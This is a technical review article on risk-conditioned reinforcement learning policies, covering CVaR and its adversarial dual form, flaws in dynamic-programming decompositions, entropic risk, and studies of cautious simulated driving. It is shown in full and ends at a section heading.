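# Risk-conditioned policies: setting the caution of a reinforcement learning agent after training

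## Choosing the degree of caution before or after training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent's actions change the state of its environment (a simulator, a game, a room with a robot in it), which produces a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Most such training aims to maximize the average reward, which may be the wrong target for a car or a walking robot because a few bad runs can matter more than many good ones. Researchers have therefore developed ways to train agents that give up some average reward for protection against bad runs. In many of these methods, the amount to give up is set before training, and changing it requires training again. A risk-conditioned policy takes the degree of caution as an input, so an operator or another program can set it once the agent is in use.

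The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The return is the sum of rewards the agent collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Designers usually discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that this sum is a random variable, because chance affects the environment and sometimes the policy, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The critic is a second network, trained to predict the return that follows a given situation and action. An ordinary critic predicts the mean return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, so its output differs between a steady policy and an erratic one with the same mean.

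### Training against an adversary

Minimax training can make a policy cautious by training it against an adversary that tries to minimise its return. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two networks together on simulated balancing, swimming and walking tasks. One network controlled the robot, while the other pushed it at points chosen by the researchers, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of a two-legged runner. The adversary received the negative of the robot's reward. The researchers alternated between updating the robot's policy with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the policy fixed. They reasoned that errors in a simulator, such as the wrong friction, affect a robot much as extra forces do, so a policy that withstands the adversary's pushes should also cope with unfamiliar friction.

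The adversary budget, ε, limits how strongly the adversary may perturb forces, actions, observations or dynamics. In the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, it is the largest force the adversary can apply. When ε is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as ε rises, the policy trains on worse episodes. Very large forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task.

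A high budget can hinder learning because an agent that cannot solve the task at all under attack loses the feedback it needs to improve, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A high budget does harm even when training finds the true optimum, because the minimax objective optimizes for the worst perturbation the budget permits, however unlikely it is. A walking robot that must survive a hard shove at any step has to keep a stance from which it can recover, and that stance slows it down even on floors where nobody shoves it.

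If every way of doing the task loses too much under the permitted attacks, the best policy is not to do the task. Schott and colleagues show this on a small grid. One corner cell, the goal, carries a positive reward, certain other cells end the episode with a reward of −1, and an adversary may alter where each move leads. When the adversary's budget is rather large, the standard exact method for such problems produces a policy that avoids the path to the goal. A perturbed move near the path can end in a losing cell, while an agent that stays away receives zero reward.

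*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) attributes the excess caution to a badly chosen range of adversaries, which skews training towards events that are unlikely in the real world. It reduces this caution by replacing the single worst adversary with an average over the worst k in a set, but somebody still has to choose k and the range before training.

A budget can also be so low that the policy learns little from the attacks. The right value depends on where the agent will work, which may change for the same robot within a week. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. If a detour is only slightly worse, a robust policy should take it, but if the bridge is the only way across, the attacks in training must be weak enough that crossing remains possible.

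### Caution as a choice of what to average

Changing the quantity that training maximises can also make an agent cautious, even if the environment stays the same. A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number. The most common one in this field is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the risk level. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean and the agent is risk-neutral. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) used it to choose portfolios. They worked with losses instead of returns, and their confidence level is the fraction of outcomes left out of the average, so a level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

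Take two delivery routes. Route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Route B always returns 5. The mean of A is 9 − 2 = 7, so a risk-neutral agent takes A. For CVaR at some α of at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of trips on route A consists of all the bad trips (probability 0.1) and enough good ones to fill the remainder (probability α − 0.1). Their average is

CVaR of A = [0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10] / α = 10 − 3/α.

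Route B has a CVaR of 5 at every level. The two routes have equal CVaR when 10 − 3/α = 5, which gives α = 0.6. An agent that maximises CVaR takes A when α is above 0.6 and B when it is below. When α is under 0.1, the worst fraction contains only bad trips, so the CVaR of A stays at −20.

Many papers define CVaR a little differently, as the mean of all returns at or below a cut-off called the value-at-risk, which is the smallest return z such that outcomes of z or worse have probability at least α. For smooth distributions the definitions agree. For route A they do not: at α = 0.6 the cut-off is 10, every trip falls at or below it, and the formula yields 7 instead of 5. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, accordingly state it for continuous distributions only, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for distributions with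 such lumps in them. A version that holds in all cases appears in the work of Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*:

CVaR = the maximum over η of { η − (1/α) × E[(η − Z)₊] },

where Z is the return, E is the mean, η is an adjustable threshold and (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which a return falls short of it, or zero. For route A with α of at least 0.1 the best threshold is 10. The shortfall is then 30 with probability 0.1, which again gives 10 − 3/α.

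The calculation is even easier with a distributional critic. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, write CVaR as the average of the predicted quantiles from 0 up to α. For route A, a trained critic predicts −20 for the lowest tenth of the quantiles and 10 for the rest, so the average over the lowest six tenths (α = 0.6) is 5. Changing α only changes which quantiles are averaged, so the critic doesn't have to relearn its prediction for a given policy. However, the policy that was best for the old α may not be best for the new one.

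### The adversary inside CVaR

CVaR looks like an attitude to luck, and minimax training like preparation for an opponent. But CVaR is itself a minimax quantity. Let an adversary rewrite the probabilities of the outcomes under one restriction: it may raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. The lowest mean return that it can produce is exactly the CVaR at level α. In the notation of Grand-Clément, with α for the risk level,

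CVaR of Z = the minimum of E′[Z] over all P′ with 0 ≤ P′(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω,

where P holds the original probabilities, P′ the adversary's, and E′ is the mean under P′. This is the dual form of CVaR. It holds because the adversary does best by raising the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until it has used up a total probability of 1. Since every raised outcome counts 1/α times as much as before, the total runs out just when the adversary has covered the worst fraction α. Everything better gets probability zero, and what remains is the average over the worst fraction.

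In the route example, α = 0.6 lets the adversary multiply a probability by up to 1.67. It raises the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.167, which leaves 0.833 for the return of 10. The mean of A falls to 8.33 − 3.33 = 5, the same value as before. The results for other levels follow.

| Risk level α | Largest factor 1/α | Probability of −20 after reweighting | CVaR of route A | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
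| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 7 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 6.25 | A |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.167 | 5 | equal |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.333 | 0 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | −20 | B |

In the dual form, α describes how wrong the assumed probabilities may be, an interpretation that may be more useful to an engineer. If the designers trust a simulator not to understate the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of two, they can expect a mean return of at least the CVaR at α = 0.5.

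*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from single choices to whole episodes. Its adversary multiplies the probabilities of the next state at each step, and the product of these factors along any complete trajectory may not exceed a budget η. The worst expected result under that budget equals the CVaR at level 1/η. An adversary with η = 1.67 can apply the full factor at one junction or a factor of about 1.29 at each of two, but it cannot apply the full factor at every step. This limit depends on applying CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode (static risk). Applying it again at every step (nested risk) is much more pessimistic.

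The same limit appears in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), where the state includes the adversary's remaining budget and the adversary cannot multiply the probability of any history of the episode by more than the permitted factor. Godbout and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game. Their adversary starts each episode with a budget of 1/α, and after every step the algorithm divides the remaining budget by the factor the adversary had applied to the probability of the state that followed. The budget therefore grows if the adversary had lowered that state's probability. They prove that the agent's policy has the best possible CVaR at the game's equilibrium, provided the networks are flexible enough to represent the optimal players, and that a policy within some margin of equilibrium is within the same margin of the best CVaR.

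Other risk measures also have an adversary of this sort. Grand-Clément sets out the general theorem for coherent risk measures, which satisfy four consistency conditions (for example, doubling every return doubles the measure). Each coherent measure equals the lowest mean over a set of altered distributions, and the set differs from measure to measure. Entropic value-at-risk, for example, limits the overall divergence between the altered and original distributions instead of capping each outcome's probability separately.

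### What reweighting cannot reach

A low α cannot replace a strong adversary, because the adversary inside CVaR only reweights outcomes that already occur in training. An outcome with zero probability still has zero probability after reweighting. Godbout and colleagues state explicitly that their adversary may change the probabilities only of next states that were already reachable.

Route B returned 5 on every training run, so there is nothing to reweight, and its CVaR is 5 however small α becomes. If a bridge on route B can collapse but never did so in training, no setting of α will steer the agent away from it. The grid of Schott and colleagues is a similar case, since every move there has one certain result. With a deterministic policy, CVaR at any level would equal the plain return, and the agent would head for the goal. The adversary that deterred the agent, however, could send it to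 cells that the move would never have reached, because the adversary's budget measured how far it moved the agent from the cell where the move should have ended.

Operations researchers make the same distinction between sets of probability distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a widely used type of set whose distributions give probability only to outcomes that are possible under the reference distribution. The set behind CVaR is of this type. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) contrasts such sets with Wasserstein balls, which are defined by how far probability has to move between outcomes. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to unobserved outcomes, which the paper says protects against rare events.

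Like Wasserstein robustness, a force-applying adversary goes beyond the situations seen in ordinary training, since it can push a robot into positions that undisturbed training never produces. But an adversary that can only push the robot cannot make a pedestrian step out more often, as reweighting can, so neither method protects against everything the other does. There is also no general way to convert between the two. Pinto and colleagues present the size of the force as a replacement for α and say that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile, but they give no formula.

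This qualifies an argument that robotics papers make for CVaR. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, cite guaranteed robustness to modelling errors as a reason for using such measures on a robot. The guarantee covers errors in the probabilities of events but not events missing from training, which call for more varied training. Choi and colleagues added variety by randomly setting the interval between the robot's decisions to 0.12, 0.14 or 0.16 seconds at the start of each simulated episode. A low α can then give extra weight to the episodes in which a slow response ended badly.

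### Ways to postpone the choice

The most direct way to keep the choice open until after training is to train one policy that takes the risk level, α, as an input. Choi and colleagues wanted a robot that could be cautious near pedestrians but still get through narrow passages, where a cautious policy might stop. They thought training a separate policy for each setting would take too many resources, so they gave α to both the policy and the critic. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They argue that medical advice and casual conversation call for different risk levels, and that no single level is likely to suit every user. During training, they sample α at random from a range and maximise the CVaR at the sampled level, averaged over the samples. They also show that, under smoothness assumptions, the loss at levels not used in training exceeds the loss at the trained levels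 by at most an amount proportional to the gap between neighbouring levels.

The agent can also adjust its risk level α while it runs, without an operator. Zhang and colleagues describe one navigation system that sets α from the lower tail of its own predicted returns, and another that lowers α as obstacles get closer. They object that both systems rely on a rule written in advance and on signals that may not reflect the hazard. They add that training usually holds α constant through an episode, so the policy has little training with an α that changes partway through.

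A designer can also train several policies at different settings, store them all, and choose among them during use. Liu and colleagues reject this for language models because it requires repeated training and storing many copies. Robotics would still require the repeated training, but storage is less of a problem there because a policy can be tiny. The policies that Pinto and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and a hundred of them would fit easily on a robot's computer.

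The alternative to all three is to keep one fixed setting and retrain when it proves wrong. Every change of ε or α then requires another training run, but the network only has to learn one degree of caution. A conditioned network has to learn the whole range with the same capacity, so it might do worse at each setting. Liu and colleagues report that their conditioned language model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level.

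## Solving a known decision problem for every risk level at once

A network that receives the risk level α as an input may do badly because it lacks capacity or training, or because no single solution could have served every level. Small decision problems make it possible to separate these causes. When the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities are known and few enough to list, a computer can solve the problem by dynamic programming, which repeatedly calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow until the values settle. For the mean return, one value per state is enough, because the best way to continue does not depend on how the agent reached that state. With CVaR it can, because an agent that has already lost heavily may have reason to act differently from one in the same state that has lost nothing.

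### Risk over an episode and risk at every step

Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each of which loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. There is no discounting, and α = 0.1. The return is −20 with probability 0.01, −10 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. The worst tenth of episodes contains all the double losses and half of the single ones, so

static CVaR = [0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × (−10)] / 0.1 = −11.

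Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the last step. The worst tenth of that step's outcomes is the loss, so the step has a value of −10. At the start, the total is therefore −20 if the first step brings a loss and −10 otherwise. The worst tenth of these totals is −20. This is the same result as if a double loss were certain, though it happens once in a hundred episodes. Chow and colleagues call the nested version very conservative because its adversary can do maximum harm at every step.

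Lim and Malik (2022) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the nested calculation can also be too lenient. For example, the first step might lead with probability 0.1 to a state with a certain loss of 6, and otherwise to a state with a loss of 10 with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes contains all the losses of 10 (probability 0.045) and enough losses of 6 to fill the remainder, so static CVaR is −7.8. The nested calculation first replaces the uncertain state with its own CVaR of −5. The certain loss of 6 is then the worst outcome of the first step, so the result is −6.

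Nested risk remains popular because ordinary dynamic programming can solve it with one value per state. Its plans are also time-consistent, meaning that an agent that reconsiders halfway has no reason to change its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly. But a nested value is hard to interpret. The −20 above, for example, is not the average of any fraction of episodes that an operator would have chosen by setting α to 0.1.

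### A value for every state and level

Chow and colleagues kept the static objective and added the current risk level, y, to the state. It starts at α and changes after every transition. Written for rewards instead of their costs, the recursion is

V(x, y) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ ξ(x′) P(x′|x, a) [ r(x, a, x′) + γ V(x′, y ξ(x′)) ],

where the sum runs over the next states x′. The adversary's factors ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/y, and the reweighted probabilities ξ(x′)P(x′|x, a) must add up to 1. When the agent arrives in x′, its new level is y ξ(x′).

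In the two-step example, the adversary can apply its whole factor of 10 to a first loss and give a lucky first step a factor of 0. Other choices do equal damage. After the loss the level is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the remaining step counts at its mean of −1, and the total is −11 as before. The level rises after a loss because, if the worst tenth of episodes consists of those that begin with a loss, all their continuations belong to it and count equally.

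Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, a computer cannot store V for every y. Chow and colleagues computed V at a limited number of levels and interpolated between them. They interpolated y × V rather than V because, for a return with finitely many possible values, the product of y and CVaR is piecewise linear in y. The finished table covers every level, and they claimed that it gives the best policy for every starting α and state.

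The test problem was a simulated vehicle crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle slips to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run. The computation took about two hours for 21 risk levels. Lower values of α produced slightly longer routes and fewer collisions.

The researchers then tested the policies on inaccurate maps. They shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, kept the policies computed for the original map, and ran 400 trials on 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, and the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the α = 0.11 policy, about 4% higher. These must be discounted costs, since the start is 48 moves from the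 destination. With γ = 0.95, no route can have a discounted cost above 20, so the 4% understates the extra distance.

The original model did not include collisions with shifted obstacles, so the CVaR guarantee does not cover them. The cautious policy probably handled the shifts because the room its route left for slips was also enough for an obstacle one cell out of place.

### Why the recursion can fail

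The claim that the table holds the best policy for every level turned out to be wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. An episode begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and receive −50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6.

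At α = 0.5, an agent that declines has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of its episodes are those that start in state 1. An agent that gambles has a CVaR of [0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10] / 0.5 = −14. The best attainable value is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the probabilities that hurt this policy most. In the recursion, the adversary picks first, and the agent chooses its action knowing the resulting level. Let w be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1; in this example, the level in that state is also w. The adversary's best choice against an agent that declines would be w = 1, but at level 1 the agent is risk-neutral and takes the gamble, which has a mean of 40. Its best choice against an agent that gambles would be w = 0.4, but at that level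 the agent declines, and the overall value is 6. The adversary therefore does best with w = 0.6, which gives a value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

An adversary that has to move first can never do more damage than one that moves second, so any error in the recursion makes the CVaR too high. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the order made no difference. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix the error. The resulting policy can also be wrong. At level 0.6, both actions have a CVaR of exactly 0 in state 1, so the table does not favour declining, although gambling would lower the agent's true CVaR to −14.

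Hau and colleagues also showed that the recursion is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the adversary's choice. They showed that a similar recursion for value-at-risk, the cut-off return itself, finds optimal policies, because the agent's choice and the choice of levels are then both maximisations, whose order can be swapped. The grid-world failure counts also remain valid, since Chow and colleagues obtained them by simulating the policies, but the experiment can no longer show that those policies were the best available.

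Godbout and Durand's *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) presents a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the running risk level is optimal for all starting levels, whichever algorithm computes it. They conclude that practitioners should train separate policies for the risk profiles they need.

The proof covers only policies that see just the state and the running level, so it isn't a serious objection to risk-conditioned policies in general. A policy that also receives the starting α as a fixed input can act differently for α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 even when the running levels coincide, so in principle it can contain the best policy for each. Because it is an existence proof, it also doesn't establish how much a shared policy loses in ordinary problems.

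### Tracking a target instead of a level

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, had already described a method that avoids the error. It uses the formula that gives CVaR as a maximum over a threshold η. The agent's choice of policy is a maximisation too, so the order is harmless. For a fixed η, the agent has to minimise its expected shortfall below η, and ordinary dynamic programming can do this if the state includes the remaining target, s. The target starts at η, and after a reward r it becomes

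s′ = (s − r)/γ.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that the current state and s together hold everything the agent needs to know about the past. An outer search then finds the best starting target.

The risk level appears only in the outer search. One table of shortfalls, computed for all targets, therefore serves every α, which is what Chow and colleagues had wanted from their table of levels. In the problem of Hau and colleagues, the smallest shortfall in state 1 comes from declining when the target is below about 33 (for targets under −50 the choice makes no difference) and from gambling when it is higher. The search over starting targets then gives these results:

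| Risk level α | Best starting target | CVaR if the agent declines | CVaR if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 0 | −14 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.9 | −7.1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 100 or more | 5 | 25 |

At each level the best target leads to the action with the higher CVaR.

Using targets instead of risk levels makes the table less convenient, because a target can be any number while a risk level lies between 0 and 1. This is why many researchers had preferred risk levels. Lim and Malik note that an agent learning from experience may also need to encounter the same transition many times under different targets. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines a running record of this kind, called stock, with tables that hold whole return distributions. Earlier work had found that without such a record, distributional dynamic programming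 can optimise only expected utilities, which are averages of some fixed function of the return.

Bäuerle and Ott also suggest letting the decision maker fix the target instead of the risk level. The plan is then time-consistent, because an agent that reconsiders after some rewards pursues what remains of the target. A target such as not finishing below −10 may also be easier to specify than an α, at least where rewards have natural units such as money or minutes.

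### Every policy for entropic risk

Entropic risk needs neither a target nor a changing level. It replaces the mean return with

Ent of Z = −(1/β) × log E[exp(−βZ)],

where β > 0 sets the caution. The exponential gives large losses extra weight. As β approaches 0 the measure approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so rewards already collected contribute only a constant factor, which doesn't change which action is best next. Without discounting, the static and nested versions are the same. In the two-step example with β = 0.1, both give an entropic value of −1.59 for each step and −3.17 for the episode. With discounting, β is multiplied by γ at each step, so it depends only on the time step.

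But few people would know whether they want β = 0.1 or β = 0.01. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), Marthe, Bounan and colleagues therefore compute the optimal policies for all values of β, which they call the optimality front. They use this set to approximate the best policy for measures that are easier to interpret, such as CVaR or the probability of falling below a threshold. In the gambling problem, the front contains two policies. Gambling is best for β below about 0.0156, and declining is best above that. Choosing the one with the higher CVaR gives the right action in every row of the table.

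In a longer problem, the CVaR-optimal policy may depend on past rewards and not be on the front, so the method is approximate for CVaR. It can be exact for entropic value-at-risk. According to the formula in Hau and colleagues, this measure at level α is the maximum over β of the entropic risk plus (log α)/β. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising over both the policy and β, which a search along the front does for every α. Entropic value-at-risk never exceeds CVaR at the same level, so the policy found by this search has a CVaR at least as high as its entropic value-at-risk.

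### When the level stays fixed

In many deep learning methods, the agent instead takes the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR at level α, as estimated by a distributional critic. It uses the same α at every state and does not track past rewards or a target.

Like static CVaR, the rule considers the whole remaining return, and like nested CVaR, it applies the same α at every state. Lim and Malik prove that in general it optimises neither. The gambling problem shows a conflict with static CVaR. At α = 0.7, the gamble has a CVaR of 14.3 from state 1, so an agent that follows the rule accepts it. Over whole episodes, however, gambling has a CVaR of −7.1, compared with 2.9 for declining.

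Lim and Malik give an example with two steps. With numbers that meet their conditions, the first step gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between another draw from the same lottery and a certain reward of 0.01. Let α = 0.1. The worst tenth of the second lottery's outcomes are all 0, so the rule chooses the certain 0.01, and the CVaR of the whole episode is 0.01. If the agent always takes the lottery instead, both rewards are 0 with probability only 0.04, so the worst tenth of episodes averages (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 1)/0.1 = 0.6.

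Another of the paper's examples shows how the fixed-level rule differs from nested CVaR. The agent can accept a guaranteed 0.01 immediately or enter a two-stage draw that pays 0 if both stages go badly, each with probability 0.2, and 1 otherwise. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the bad outcome at each stage is treated as certain, so the agent takes the 0.01. Under the fixed-level rule, the agent evaluates the complete distribution of the draw, whose CVaR is again 0.6, and enters it.

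Lim and Malik's remedy is to restore the target. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets the target to the α-quantile of the critic's predicted return. After each reward, it updates the target with Bäuerle and Ott's formula and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall from the target. In the two-step lottery, the target starts at 1 and stays there if the first step pays 0. The expected shortfall is then 0.2 for the lottery and 0.99 for the certain payment, so the agent takes the lottery. A single predicted distribution per state and action is enough when the best policy does not depend on history. It is not known whether training always converges to that policy.

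The static, nested and fixed-level rules all maximise the mean at α = 1 and all guard against the worst possible return as α approaches 0, so they differ only in between. At these intermediate values, a fixed α means that each action has the best CVaR for the return still to come, given how the agent will act later. The policy may still not have the best average over the worst fraction α of episodes, and lowering α can even make that average worse. In the two-step lottery, a risk-neutral agent takes the lottery and averages 0.6 over its worst tenth of episodes. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 to protect that tenth would reduce its average to 0.01. The effect of a setting therefore has to be measured on complete episodes.

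## A simulated car that takes its risk level as an input

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2020, first posted in November 2019), Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov trained an early neural policy that takes the risk level α as an input along with its observations. The policy drives a simulated car that has to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway. The method applies the same α to the remaining return at every state, so it is not guaranteed to maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

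### A critic that predicts a mean and a variance

Tang and colleagues treat the return as normally distributed, so two numbers describe it completely: its mean m and its variance v. The critic predicts both, and it learns each from its own predictions one step later. If r is the reward for the step and m′ and v′ are the mean and variance predicted at the next state, then

m = E[r + γm′],

v = E[r² + 2γrm′ + γ²(v′ + m′²)] − m².

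Suppose a step brings no reward and there is no discounting. The car is equally likely to reach a state with a mean of 10 or one with a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 9. The mean before the step is 5, and the variance is 9 + 50 − 25 = 34. Of this, 9 is the uncertainty that remains after the step, and 25 comes from not knowing which state will follow.

CVaR is then m − kσ, where σ is the standard deviation (the square root of v) and the multiplier k grows as α falls. To update the policy, the algorithm takes a state and an α, computes the policy's action, and calculates how a small change in that action would affect m − kσ. It then adjusts the policy's weights to raise this value. If slightly more throttle would add 2 to the mean and 1.5 to the standard deviation, the change would raise CVaR at k = 0.8 but lower it at k = 1.75.

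The theorem behind this update assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Other drivers make a junction unpredictable, so the theorem does not strictly cover the driving tasks, and the evidence for the method there comes from the experiments.

During training, the algorithm draws α at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end, so the critic can learn what return follows if the car keeps driving at this α. The critic's predictions have to depend on α too, because the return depends on how the car drives afterwards.

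### What the printed formula means

The usual multiplier follows from averaging the lower quantiles. The τ-quantile of a normal return is m + σΦ⁻¹(τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Averaging over τ from 0 to α gives

CVaR = m − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the density, the familiar bell curve. Tang and colleagues print φ(α)/Φ(α) as the multiplier instead. The two expressions give quite different results.

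| Input α | Usual multiplier | Printed multiplier, read literally | Worst fraction that the printed version averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

On a literal reading, inputs from 0 to 1 would cover true CVaR levels of only about 0.5 to 0.84. A lower input would still make the agent more cautious, but the most cautious setting would average the worst half of outcomes, and α = 1 would not be risk-neutral.

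This may only be loose notation. The printed expression is correct if its α is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean, which is −1.28 for the worst tenth. *GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, contains this kind of slip, restating a related formula with Φ(α) where Φ⁻¹(α) must be intended. Tang and colleagues do not make clear which version their program used, so their results for α = 0.1 may or may not concern the worst tenth of outcomes.

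### Applying the risk level only when choosing actions

Tang and colleagues argue that one cannot get an adjustable car just by training an ordinary risk-neutral agent with a distributional critic and then, in use, picking the action whose predicted return has the best CVaR. The critic predicts the return on the assumption that the old risk-neutral policy will make every later decision, but an agent that chooses cautiously at every step will drive differently.

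For example, a car can take a detour that always returns 3, or drive to a junction. At the junction it has the same choice as in the example of the two delivery routes. Taking a narrow gap returns 10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, while waiting for a wider gap returns 5. A risk-neutral driver takes the narrow gap, so the critic trained on this driver predicts the narrow gap's returns for any car that drives to the junction. At α = 0.1 those returns have a CVaR of −20, which is worse than 3, so the car takes the detour. A policy trained at α = 0.1 would drive to the junction, wait and receive 5.

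The argument applies whenever α would change a later decision that matters to the present one. It does not apply at the last such decision, where a car already at the junction compares −20 with 5 and correctly waits, or when later decisions would be the same for every α. Even where the predictions are wrong, choosing by them may be better than using no caution at all. In the example, the certain 3 is worse than 5, but its CVaR is far better than the risk-neutral driver's.

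Results from driving simulations are also mixed. Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2021) learned the return distribution offline and applied the risk criterion only while driving. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), this made intersection crossings safer. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), an agent in the driving simulator CARLA chose actions by a low quantile of the predicted return only during evaluation. It did better on almost every safety measure than an agent that chose by the mean. However, it collided with other cars more often, with about half the impact.

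*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) describes an agent that draws its risk level α uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training episode and applies it to the critic's predicted quantiles. A user can then adjust α during operation. Because α varies in training, the agent encounters the situations that cautious driving leads to. But unless the critic also receives α as an input, its predictions cannot reflect how later driving differs with the risk level.

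Another weakness is that the critic's risk predictions can be wrong even when the old policy does make all the later decisions. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained agents with distributional critics on small versions of Atari games. He then restarted each game thousands of times from the same state, forced one of two actions, and let the trained policy continue. This measured the true distribution of the returns that the critic is trained to predict. He looked at states where the critic predicted the largest differences in risk and where one action was in fact safer at α = 0.1. With one common type of critic, choosing by predicted CVaR found the safer action in 81% of these states in Breakout, against 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest the figures were 34% and 63%, so choosing by predicted CVaR was worse than ignoring risk.

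On a test corridor where each step offered a safe reward or a visible gamble with the same mean, the same type of critic picked the safer action 99–100% of the time. Choosing actions from a risk-neutral critic therefore seems most defensible when the risk is large and the agent can observe its cause, as is probably true at many junctions. In the games, most of the agents' strongest predictions about risk were false even when Prasad trained them to maximise a risk measure, CVaR at α = 0.25. His critics predict a whole distribution instead of a mean and variance, so the experiments do not directly test the car of Tang and colleagues. But a risk-conditioned policy also learns from a critic, and if that critic predicts false differences in risk, the policy would be cautious in the wrong places.

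### Left turns and merges

In the first driving task, the car makes an unprotected left turn, where no signal holds back the oncoming traffic. In the second, it merges into highway traffic. The reward includes a penalty for collisions. Tang and colleagues found that with a penalty of −1000 the cars stopped attempting the manoeuvre, so simply raising the penalty is not a reliable way to make the car careful.

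To see why, suppose that completing the turn earns 100, staying put earns nothing, and a collision incurs a penalty of 1000. Attempting the turn is then worthwhile on average only if fewer than one in eleven attempts ends in a collision. A car that has just begun to learn collides much more often than that, so it learns to stay put and gets no more practice at turning. A risk-conditioned policy may escape this trap because some of its training episodes have α near 1, and these can keep supplying examples of completed turns even after the car rarely attempts them at low α.

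The trained controller drove conservatively at one end of the range of α and more riskily at the other. Tang and colleagues then changed the simulation parameters substantially without retraining. They report that the risk-averse policies generalised significantly better than other reinforcement learning methods. They also tested how well the policies transferred to CARLA.

Tang and colleagues' own tables weaken this conclusion for the merge. Under the changed parameters, only 1% to 11% of merges succeeded when α was 0.1 or lower, although they describe success as remaining high. A car that hardly ever merges has few chances to collide while merging, so a low collision rate at these settings is weak evidence of skilful driving. The lowest risk levels probably made the car refuse to merge, as the larger penalty had. An operator would have to find the lowest α at which the car still merges,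 and that value could change with the traffic. The delay also matters, but they give completion times only in a graph.

### Tests of the Gaussian critic and what replaced it

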